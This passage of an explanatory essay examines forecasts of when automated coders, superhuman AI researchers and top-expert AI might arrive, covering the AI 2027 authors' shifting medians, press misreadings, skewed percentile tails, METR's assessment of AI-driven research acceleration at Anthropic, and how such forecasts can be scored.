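| Implying that the authors had been confident of 2027 | Guardian, Inc, Daily Mirror |
| Comparing the old mode with the new model's date at median inputs | Guardian, Independent, Washington Post, Daily Mirror |
| Comparing the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median | Washington Post |
| Treating a forecast made with Lifland's inputs as Kokotajlo's view | Guardian, Independent, Washington Post, Daily Mirror |

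Comparing a mode with a median can make a forecast seem to have moved later when it hasn't changed. In the lognormal example, the two are more than three years apart.

The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, republished from the Guardian, says the authors moved their forecast for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s, and gives 2034 for superintelligence. The new dates don't match anyone's median. The press took them from the project's website, which by default displayed a run with Lifland's median inputs. Kokotajlo's own inputs gave an automated coder in late 2029, and his median for AGI was December 2030. He therefore expected AI to match top experts at nearly everything around the time the story said he expected it to code on its own.

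The report also quotes a post in which Kokotajlo wrote that his team's timelines were longer than 2027 at publication and had since become a bit longer. It leaves out the end of the post, where he gave his current estimate as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

The project's own record of AGI medians allows a fairer comparison. When a forecast gives only a year, both the project and the table use the middle of that year.

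| Comparison for AGI | April 2025 | January 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's mode with his median | 2027 | December 2030 | 3.5 years |
| Kokotajlo's median with his median | 2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median with his median | 2031 | January 2035 | 3.5 years |

The first row uses 2027 as the mode for AGI, as the foreword does. Mixing the mode with the median adds a year to Kokotajlo's delay. Without that extra year, the change is still large for a nine-month period, and almost none of it comes simply from time passing without the milestone. In the lognormal example, nine such months move the median by only about two months. The newspapers were right that the forecasters had moved their dates later.

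They also exaggerated the authors' earlier confidence, though the Guardian's text does say that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines. However, a change of milestone made the shift in dates look smaller than it was. The scenario's 2027 date was for a superhuman coder and the new model's was for the less demanding automated coder, so a new date for the superhuman coder would have been later still.

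The AI Futures Project shares some of the blame. It admits that it had not reported its new mode or its old medians very prominently, so a journalist who wanted to compare mode with mode or median with median would have had to search for the numbers. The website did say that its default forecast used Lifland's inputs, and the project has since changed the default to Kokotajlo's. The team says it also wrote to every outlet about the errors, and that the only one that replied denied that anything was wrong.

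## What do the 10th and 90th percentiles show that the median hides?

In December 2025 Eli Lifland's median date for the automated coder (AC) was mid-2032. His 10th percentile was mid-2027 and his 90th was 2085, according to the AI Futures Project. He therefore put 40% of his probability in the five years between the 10th percentile and the median, and another 40% in the more than fifty years between the median and the 90th. That averages 8 percentage points a year before the median and less than 1 a year after it.

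Forecasts of arrival dates are usually skewed this way, but Lifland's is more skewed than a lognormal forecast would be. At the end of 2025, his 10th percentile was 1.5 years away and his median was 6.5 years away, or 4.3 times as far. In a lognormal forecast, the 90th percentile would in turn be 4.3 times as far away as the median, which puts it in 2054, three decades before Lifland's.

The August 2026 forecasts for AC, from Lifland and colleagues, have the same shape:

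| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Early side | Late side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 10 months | 2.4 years |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 2 years | 21 years |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 2.6 years | 41 years |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for the arrival of an AC are about two years apart. Their 10th percentiles are close, so they almost agree on how soon an AC could arrive, but their 90th percentiles are forty years apart.

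### What makes an early date possible

An early AC doesn't require anything unusual to happen. In the simple uplift model, the fastest of the 27 combinations of inputs gives an AC in spring 2027. That combination assumes only that uplift is 3x today and 10x at AC, and that the extra speed keeps doubling every 3.5 months.

Two kinds of acceleration can bring the date forward further. One is the superexponential trend in time horizons. In a discussion on its blog, the AI Futures Project's Kokotajlo defended this trend with a toy model in which the quality of work rises in a straight line with the time spent on it. The AI starts ahead of a person but gains less from each extra hour, and its horizon is the task length at which the person catches up. Suppose that a person starts at zero and gains 1 point an hour, while the AI starts at 4 points (the numbers are invented):

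| AI's gain per hour | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon in hours | 8 | 10 | 13 | 20 | 40 | Unlimited |

The AI improves by equal steps, but its horizon rises steeply at the end. A reader objected that extra time helps both people and AI less and less, so the lines should bend. Kokotajlo replied that bent lines give the same qualitative result. The reader also thought that an AI could be superhuman without an unlimited horizon. A career contains perhaps ten years of pure software work, so an AI that reliably completes ten-year tasks would already qualify. Kokotajlo accepted this as reasonable. Early dates therefore don't depend entirely on the disputed curve, because an exponential trend can also produce them if the threshold for superhuman ability is low enough.

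The other kind of acceleration is AI's help with research, which can compound. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation then implies superintelligence within a year. For example, if AI has already doubled the pace of progress, the next year's worth of progress at the old pace takes six months. If that progress doubles the pace again, the following year's worth takes three months, and so on, so that all the later steps together fit into one year. This assumes that nothing weakens the effect, but the constraints on the feedback loop described earlier could all do so.

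### Why the late side is so long

Ordinary uncertainty about the inputs can't produce a date as late as 2070. The slowest of the 27 combinations still gives an AC in autumn 2030. For the AC to arrive in October 2070, each doubling of the extra speed would have to take about seven years instead of eight months. The late tail therefore consists mostly of futures in which the present trend does not continue.

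A slowdown in compute growth can make the late side of a forecast longer than the early side. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a forecaster's 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile for how many more tenfold increases in effective compute an AC needs are two, four and six. Starting in 2026, effective compute grows tenfold every year, but from 2030 money and chips run short and each tenfold increase takes four years. Her 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile dates are then the starts of 2028, 2030 and 2038. Her uncertainty about the requirement is symmetric, but her 90th percentile date is eight years after the median, while her 10th percentile date is two years before it.

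Lifland also inferred from this, in the same blog discussion, that evidence for an earlier AC should usually make a forecaster more confident about the date. Evidence for a later one may make her less confident, because more of the possible dates then fall in the years of slow growth.

The trend could also break if current methods lack an essential ability. Kokotajlo, who is generally unimpressed by claims about the limits of current AI, suggested two candidates in December 2025, continual learning (learning while working) and data efficiency (learning from few examples). He thought AI might be only a few years from human-level performance at both, but wouldn't have been surprised if it had made only a small fraction of the progress needed.

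He also doubted that AI needs either ability to automate research. For instance, a company could collect the experience of all its deployed agents and update the model often. If he is right, the missing abilities hardly delay the explosion, because automated researchers would soon develop them. Otherwise, companies may need a scientific breakthrough that no one can predict from trends.

The last source of late dates is error in the model itself. This is partly why Lifland's own 90th percentile is 2085, while the model's is 2062.

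### Widening the tails by hand

Lifland's colleagues made similar adjustments. Kokotajlo's widened December distribution included a 9% chance that AI would transform events by the end of 2026. He distrusted the METR trend, though he knew of no better single source of evidence. He also had private information, which he expected would make his dates earlier.

A small change to a forecast can have a large effect on its tail. As the AI Futures Project explains in its August update, Halstead lowered the model's probability of an AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. The second cut nearly doubled the chance of no AC by 2035. Some of the omissions he listed pointed towards earlier dates, such as higher investment in compute than the model assumed, and others towards later dates, including problems nobody had thought of.

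If the model gave nearly 90% by January 2035, its 90th percentile probably fell soon after that. Halstead's own 90th percentile is January 2050. Cutting the probability by about ten percentage points thus made the 90th percentile almost fifteen years later.

The curve is so flat in the late years that small differences in probability can shift the forecast date by decades. In Lifland's December forecast, one percentage point corresponds to about six weeks on the early side and, on average, 16 months on the late side. The 40-year gap between his 90th percentile and Kokotajlo's therefore reflects a smaller disagreement than it seems to. Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance that the AC arrives after April 2030, whereas Lifland gives somewhat below 50%, and they would have to argue about this difference in probability.

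### What the late tail leaves out

It is unclear whether Lifland's 2085 includes the chance that governments ban advanced AI. The project's supplementary notes implied that the December 2025 forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about this, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none. Since August 2026 they have all assumed no such slowdown, so late dates now reflect only technical and economic obstacles.

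Halstead's forecast of 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035 leaves out politics, so anyone who wants to know when an AC will actually arrive has to adjust for it. If a reader sees a one-in-four chance of a slowdown that delays the AC until after 2035, her probabilities are three-quarters of Halstead's, or 45% and 60%. Her chance of an arrival after January 2035 is 40%, twice his, and her median moves from January 2029 to the early 2030s.

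The assumption is useful to people deciding whether to slow AI down, since they need to know what happens if they don't. It also makes the forecasts harder to check. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues predicted that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown, and they called for companies to pause. If companies pause and no SAR appears, we won't be able to tell whether the prediction was right.

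### Two forecasts with the same median

Suppose that two forecasters both expect a median wait of five years. Their forecasts are lognormal, with log-spreads of 1 and 0.5.

| | Log-spread of 1 | Log-spread of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 1.4 years | 2.6 years |
| Median | 5 years | 5 years |
| 90th percentile | 18 years | 9.5 years |
| Chance of arrival within two years | 18% | 3% |
| Chance of arrival between three and eight years | 38% | 67% |
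| Chance of a wait of more than ten years | 24% | 8% |

The two forecasters' medians agree, but their forecasts can justify different decisions. For example, an emergency measure might cost $10 million and prevent $100 million of damage if the milestone arrives within two years. Its expected benefit is $18 million under the first forecast and about $3 million under the second, so only the first forecaster should pay for it.

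The first forecaster also has more reason to start slow projects. If a training programme takes ten years to produce results, she gives it three times as good a chance of finishing in time as the second forecaster does. Greater uncertainty strengthens the case for both very fast and very slow work, and weakens the case for plans that are ideal only if the milestone arrives around year five.

### Do early arrivals also bring faster takeoffs?

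An intelligence explosion near the 10th percentile date might also unfold differently from one near the 90th. In the December 2025 model, early arrival tends to go with fast takeoff. Among the simulated futures that reach a superhuman coder (SC) in 2027, 35% have doublings of research speed that shorten faster than in the *AI 2027* takeoff model, compared with 17% of all futures. Someone preparing for an SC in 2027 would therefore probably have less time than usual between SC and superintelligence.

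An earlier SC tends to be followed by faster progress in the model for two reasons. Some inputs increase the effect of automation both before and after the SC, so they bring its date forward and speed up what follows. The modellers also assumed, without direct support from observation, that if AI's coding ability improves quickly, its research taste probably does too.

Kokotajlo wasn't sure that an earlier arrival means a faster takeoff. If AI reached the threshold late, companies would already have vast amounts of compute, and the first methods to reach it would probably use compute inefficiently, leaving plenty of room for quick improvement. Takeoff could then be extremely fast. In Davidson's older model, too, an early date could go with either a fast or a slow takeoff, depending on whether a low compute requirement or a wide gap made the date early.

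It is easier to predict that the political setting will differ between an early and a late arrival. In March 2026, Ord compared arrivals in 2028 and 2035 in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. In 2028 the United States would probably have the same president, and AI would have the same leading companies and main technologies. For that date, Ord would bet on something like the *AI 2027* story, in which one company recklessly starts a feedback loop. By 2035, today's leading companies might have gone bankrupt after a collapse in investment. China might have overtaken the West in chips, since American export controls would have given it an added reason to build its own industry for 13 years. Unemployment caused by AI might have made strict regulation popular.

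He can't know which of these changes will happen. But large language models didn't exist nine years before he wrote, and he expects a similar amount of change in the next nine.

### Planning for the whole range

Ord concludes that people should stop arguing over whether timelines are short or long and plan for a broad range of them. He prefers a wide distribution because well-informed people disagree and many of them are very uncertain themselves. Anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that most of those who disagree are wrong. Ord loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the pace of science. His median for its arrival is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

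His main example is Kokotajlo, whom people usually associate with short timelines. Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), as it stood in early 2026, by American presidential term:

| Presidential term | Chance that TED-AI arrives |
|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% |
| Next term | 35% |
| The one after that | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

Kokotajlo's median year is 2030, four years away, but Ord thinks most people would hear "four years" as "between three and five". A plan made only for the most likely term would miss nearly two-thirds of the probability. Ord says the forecast's 80% interval ends after 2050, which leaves at least a 10% chance of a later date. In December Kokotajlo had put the chance of no AGI in 2050 at 6%, so the far end of the distribution is hard to estimate even for one forecaster.

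Ord thinks two common reactions to such uncertainty are mistakes. One is to choose a convenient date because experts consider it possible. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to clear up, which may not happen until AI is already changing the world and only crude responses are left.

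He recommends a mix of short-term and long-term work. He thinks governments, academics and civil society should prepare more for early arrival, but that specialists in AI risk may already be neglecting projects that take five years or more, such as building research fields and organisations, writing books and completing doctorates.

The essay works this out for a book. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect, and he gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving by then. The book therefore keeps 80% of the value it would have if there were certainly enough time. In general, if a slow project has a probability p of coming too late, it has to be 1 / (1 − p) times as valuable as a quick one:

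| Chance that the slow project comes too late | How much more valuable it has to be |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |

Ord thinks people's best option is often several times as good as their second best. He guesses that when the best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after allowing for AI. But this depends on the forecast. For someone who shares Kokotajlo's median of 2030, a book that took until 2031 would need to be more than twice as valuable as the quick alternative.

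Kokotajlo's later forecasts also make him a less convincing example of broad timelines. His August 2026 interval for the AC, from January 2027 to April 2030, is just over three years wide. The easier milestone and the assumption of no slowdown explain part of the difference, but he had access to the same disagreements among experts and still chose a fairly narrow range. Ord's first argument, that peers who disagree are often right, would count against a range this narrow.

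### The case for putting early outcomes first

How much to prepare for a date depends on both its probability and how much preparation would change the outcome. Ord favours hedging towards early arrival because the world is least prepared for it. In Kokotajlo's forecast, TED-AI is most likely to arrive in the next presidential term, at 35% compared with 28% for the current term. But if a given amount of work does more than 1.25 times as much good in futures where TED-AI arrives in the current term, those futures should get more of the work.

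Ord expects many more people to work on AI safety later, so one extra person may achieve more now. This favours early work even for someone who expects an intelligence explosion to come late. Preparing too late is also a worse mistake than preparing too early. A government that prepares for 2027 and sees nothing happen has wasted some money but can try again, whereas one that prepares for 2035 may get no second chance if the explosion comes in 2027.

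People who accept this argument often warn about outcomes they don't consider the most likely. In the autumn of 2026, Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, said there was a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Mother Jones, which quoted him, reported that the consensus even among people who worry about such disasters was that they were more likely a few years away than a few months. Both claims can be true because Christiano's is about the early tail of the distribution and the consensus is about the middle.

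A weakness of the argument for early work is that it assumes preparation can still help. Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027. If no such plan exists, ordinary safety research aimed at 2027 achieves little. He concludes that people need more time, so the most useful work for an early date may be work that delays superintelligence.

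Focusing only on 2027 also has drawbacks. Mowshowitz rejects plans that need more time than that, but also plans that fail if 2027 passes without an intelligence explosion. Ord, like some readers of *AI 2027*, fears that people who name an early year will lose their credibility when it passes, and with it their influence over a later arrival. He also thinks that anyone who takes late arrival seriously should be less willing to compromise their values to please the people who run today's companies and governments.

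### How far can anyone trust the tails?

All this planning relies on the least tested parts of the forecast. Testing a 10th percentile would take many separate forecasts, to see whether about one in ten of the events happened before their 10th-percentile dates. The models date only a handful of milestones, all from the same inputs, so one unexpected burst of progress can make every date look too late at once.

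Some evidence bears on the early tail. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found most of them too slow. Superforecasters and the general public did worst, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Kokotajlo's August distribution also gave less than 4% probability to the range containing the speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic in November 2026.

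This suggests that the early tail was too thin, but the evidence has gaps. Anthropic removed the most important data from METR's published report, so outsiders can't check the estimate. The internal OpenAI data that Naam cites suggest slower progress than forecast. 18 months of fast progress can't show whether the trend will continue through a chip shortage in 2030.

The late tail is harder to check than the early one, because nobody can test a 90th percentile of 2085 for decades. The AI Futures Project uses a rule of thumb that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. METR's data start in 2019, so in December 2025 the rule supported extrapolating until about 2032, which was Lifland's median. The simulations run into the 2050s and beyond, but the modellers acknowledge that the further a simulation runs, the more likely it is to diverge from the real world.

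Poorly tested tails can still support decisions that don't need exact numbers. The emergency measure in the earlier example is worth taking whenever the chance of arrival within two years is above 10%, so a forecast of 18% can be several points too high and still justify it. A forecast of 9% or 11% is too close to the threshold to settle the decision. No plan should depend on whether the 90th percentile is 2062 or 2085, since the difference between those dates is one person's guess about what the model has missed.

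## How has new evidence moved the forecasts, and can they be scored?

After *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later until January 2026, mainly because they corrected their first model and then replaced it. Since then they have moved them earlier, mainly because AI has improved faster than they expected. The table lists their own medians, including any adjustments they made to a model's output.

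| Milestone | Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | April 2025 | – | 2030 | |
| Automated coder (AC) | December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | New milestone and new model |
| | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Data, and for Kokotajlo also judgment |
| | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | August 2026 | End of 2028 | About 2030 | |
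| | November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 | Data from METR |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | |
| | July 2025 | – | 2033 | Model corrections and data |
| | August 2025 | End of 2029 | – | Judgment |
| | November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Slower events (Kokotajlo), new model (Lifland) |
| | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Little change |
| | April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | As for AC |
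| | November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 (the group's range) | Same range | Data from METR |

The AI Futures Project has published the reasons for most of these moves. Lifland changed his forecast in July 2025 in response to the corrections to his model and the METR experiment in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down. Kokotajlo changed his in August 2025 after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt.

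More data supported the April 2026 move. Three newly tested AI systems had stayed on the fast trend in time horizons, and Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. Researchers at AI companies were also still predicting that AI would automate their work soon. The AI Futures Project gave those predictions a little weight, because if nobody at the companies expected an AC by 2029, that would be good evidence against one arriving by then. Its April update gives Lifland's previous median for an AC as early 2032, slightly earlier than the mid-2032 median in his December forecast.

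In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues described their timelines as only slightly shorter, though Kokotajlo's median for AC had moved by about seven months. Most of the new material was in their methods, which now included coding uplift and revenue. They also stated explicitly that they assumed no political delay. Anyone who had previously allowed for such delay would get an earlier date by adopting that assumption, without any new evidence about AI.

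### What METR measured at Anthropic

The November update depends heavily on one investigation. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (Cunningham, Rush and colleagues, 2026).

The central measurement, by METR, compares how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so in one year the company made about two years of progress at the earlier rate. Anthropic had reported 1.7x when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic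 has not released. The Indian Express reports that three of those models finished training between July and October.

METR then looked for the cause of the acceleration. Based on figures for training compute, it was confident that faster growth in compute was not the explanation. It also had data on algorithms, staffing, code and spending on AI agents, and held about 15 interviews, in which staff described AI mostly as an assistant that rarely contributed without people. METR concluded that AI's help probably accounted for most of the present acceleration, "perhaps" 80%, but that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

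Both the 80% and METR's overall conclusion are judgments. Most of the project's staff thought that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. Some of the team disagreed with each other about how to read the evidence.

The informal staff polls, in which people reported working up to 12 times as fast, had little influence. Infobae reports that METR considered them very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's speed-up is not the same as the whole company's.

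METR names several reasons why its estimate could be wrong:

- It could be too high because the index covers tasks with checkable answers, on which AI may be improving unusually fast.
- It could also be too high if Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. If a normal pace would have been 20% faster than the one METR measured, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.6.
- It could be too low because some growth rates had risen again recently, and because the index has at times understated gains in real-world use.

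METR found no sign that a shortage of compute or data, or a limit on improving algorithms, would stop progress within the next 12 months. This is its least secure finding. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and METR said it was not confident in its conclusion.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could freely state its conclusions and whether they depended on redacted material. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks.

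Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that an account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that many of its conclusions matched his own. He also promised a report with the company's own analysis within weeks.

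METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. One reason to trust that judgment is that METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it access to their models. Another is that it was willing to contradict Anthropic, its host. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration. But independence doesn't settle how to interpret ambiguous data, and METR says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

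### From twice the pace to 1.7x

From METR's findings, Lifland and colleagues derived a number their model can use: AI itself speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Simple arithmetic gives about the same result. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old pace and AI causes 80% of the 0.9 increase, AI contributes 0.72, which alone would raise the pace to about 1.7x. The next table shows how the result changes with the 1.9x and 80% estimates.

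| Anthropic's pace compared with its past | AI causes 50% of the extra | AI causes 80% | AI causes all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.15x | 1.24x | 1.3x |
| 1.9x | 1.45x | 1.72x | 1.9x |
| 3x | 2.0x | 2.6x | 3.0x |

In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI does not speed up overall progress by this much until the spring of 2027, so by this measure Lifland and colleagues place reality about five months ahead of the scenario. The comparison covers one quantity at one company, and it is subject to the uncertainty in METR's estimate. At the low end of METR's range, the AI-driven pace would be 1.24x, hardly more than the 1.2x that the forecasters use for May 2026.

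### How the forecasters reach 2027

Lifland and colleagues then dated SAR in several ways. Most of them simply extend a recent trend.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's recent gains in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report, at an exponential rate | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
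| Extend the growth in the speed-up that each index point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model, if software alone can produce an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The straight-line method assumes that AI's taste keeps improving at its recent rate and that automation adds no further speedup, so its date doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. The two dates in that row differ because only one allows for uncertainty in the inputs. In the fourth row, the July date assumes that AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, and the December date assumes that the staff's reports of their own speed are accurate.

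In the last method, the forecasters run the existing model with its usual ranges of inputs, keep only the simulated futures in which AI's contribution in November 2026 matches 1.7x, and read the date from those. Those futures tend to have AI that is already good at research. In the median one, AI's research taste equalled that of a median human researcher in September 2026. They also include the further speed-up from automation, which is why the date is so close.

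When the forecasters also require a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, the date moves later because most of the futures that passed the first filter grew faster than the two requirements together allow. The speed-up above 1x now has to grow from 0.2 in May to 0.7 in November, doubling about every 3.3 months.

These methods agree more closely than they would if they were independent. Nearly all start from data about Anthropic, and Davidson's version assumes the software explosion that other researchers dispute. The staff reports give the latest date, even though they are the evidence most likely to be exaggerated.

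The filter also takes the 1.7x as given, although even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of so large a speed-up below 4%. A surprising measurement can mean that the world is surprising or that the measurement is wrong. Suppose that an investigation like METR's would report such a speed-up 80% of the time if it were real, and 10% of the time if it weren't (both numbers are invented). Starting from 4%, the chance that it is real rises to

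(0.04 × 0.8) / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%

If the false-alarm rate is only 2%, the probability is 63%. Someone who thought the model too cautious and started from 10% gets 47% even with the higher false-alarm rate. Much of the case for 2027 therefore depends on how reliably METR interpreted the redacted evidence.

Lifland and colleagues concluded from this evidence that SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. Their probabilities that TED-AI will arrive before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they warned of possible modelling errors, though they thought these very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions. They also tried to work out why their August model had been so far off, but reached no firm answer.

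The two forecasters' dates moved by different amounts. If progress ran twice as fast from now on, the remaining wait would halve. That would move Kokotajlo's median for SAR from the end of 2028 to the end of 2027, and Lifland's from about 2030 to the second half of 2028. To reach 2027, Lifland also had to revise his view of how good AI already is at research, or of how much it will speed itself up.

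### How others responded

Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028 even though companies had done nothing to slow down. His disagreement with Lifland and colleagues is therefore small. He mainly objects that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, even though small differences in an accelerating trend can move the date a long way.

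He also thinks most of this information wasn't new. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he points out that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x six weeks earlier, when it released Claude Opus 5.5. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. On this view, the forecasters were late to accept statements they should have believed in September. But a company's statement about itself deserves less weight than the same finding from outsiders who have seen its data, so some of the delay was reasonable.

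Paul Christiano gave three public lectures in November, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI, which 80,000 Hours reposted as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He expects much faster gains within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research the way it has already automated mathematics. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* by Mowshowitz quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's forecast, a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. That is a harder milestone than TED-AI, so his forecast is at least as aggressive as the low end of Lifland and colleagues' range.

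Patel expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*. He also asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled. That is a good question for a group that uses revenue as one of its three ways to date the AC. Slower revenue growth could mean that index points overstate useful ability, or that the most capable models aren't on sale, as was true of the three that METR counted.

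Older doubts about an acceleration still have some force. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd warned that Claude Mythos was a single data point and that its scores might reflect an unusually large jump in training compute. METR's data resolve the concern about compute, and the unreleased models provide more data points. But Mowshowitz concedes that, from public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once at Mythos and otherwise continued at the same rate.

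The remaining rival explanation is a better training method. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found in April that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Companies adopted these models well before October 2025, so METR's earlier period already includes much of that gain. But a later improvement in training could have had a similar effect. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, because Anthropic chose not to disclose what drives the speed-up.

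### Grading the scenario along the way

Nobody can check a forecast date for SAR until SAR arrives or the date passes. But *AI 2027* also made many smaller predictions about developments leading up to SAR, and people have graded those.

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment from the autumn of 2025, found that nearly everything the scenario predicted for August had happened by the end of September, and put progress one month behind schedule. Because the scenario was less than six months old, a one-month delay meant that events were moving at about 75% to 85% of the predicted pace. The assessment added that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

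The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in the story. In the assessment it used in April 2026, events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario. In August, the figure was 70% to 90%. These figures convert directly into dates if the pace stays constant. The scenario places SC in March 2027, 23 months after publication.

| Pace compared with the scenario | Months needed | Date |
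|---|---|---|
| 65% | 35 | March 2028 |
| 70% | 33 | January 2028 |
| 90% | 26 | June 2027 |
| 100% | 23 | March 2027 |

By the August grade, the world was two to five months behind the scenario. Three months later, Lifland and colleagues estimated that it was five months ahead. Little of that change can reflect real progress, because the August grade averages many measures, while the November comparison uses only the speed-up from AI, which matters most for an intelligence explosion and is the hardest to observe.

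The 65% average also hid a much lower figure for uplift. Second Thoughts, a newsletter, objected that the average came mostly from benchmark scores and data centre construction. By the project's own estimate, uplift had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted for that point, while revenue had reached 80%. A member of the project replied that revenue had since overtaken the scenario. Both were right about the measures they cited. A grader who cares about automated research should have given uplift the most weight. The grade in early 2026 would then have been much lower than 65%, and the November evidence would have been a much bigger reversal.

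All these grades have a further weakness. A scenario is one path, and in this case its authors both chose it and graded it. A good match shows that the path was plausible, but is little evidence of whether they gave it the right probability.

### What one year can prove

Suppose someone who thinks a SAR is likely to arrive in 2027 gives it a probability of 60%, someone with a view like Mowshowitz's gives it 45%, and a sceptic gives it 10%. A common way to score these forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better.

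| Probability given | Score if a SAR arrives in 2027 | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 45% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

If 2027 passed without a SAR, the evidence would modestly favour the sceptic, by 2.25 to 1, because she gave that outcome a 90% chance and the first forecaster gave it 40%. An observer who had trusted both equally would then place about 69% of their trust in the sceptic. If a SAR did arrive, the evidence would favour the first forecaster by 6 to 1.

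The first two forecasters are much harder to separate. If the correct probability were 60%, it would take about 65 independent questions of this kind for the evidence to favour the first over the second by 20 to 1. But there is only one intelligence explosion to forecast, and the forecast doesn't apply if companies or governments slow AI development.

In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz predicts that some people will treat an uneventful 2027 as proof that everyone who warned was wrong. He compares this with the 2016 American election, when the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a real chance while others were 99% sure Hillary Clinton would win. If Clinton had won, Silver would have lost some credibility, and Mowshowitz thinks those who warned should lose about as much if 2027 is quiet. The comparison is a weaker defense for people who have called the event likely, as Lifland and colleagues now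 have.

One remedy is to make many smaller forecasts. On her site *Planned Obsolescence* (2026), Cotra scored ten predictions she had made in January for the end of 2026. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. If she was well calibrated, AI should manage four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December.

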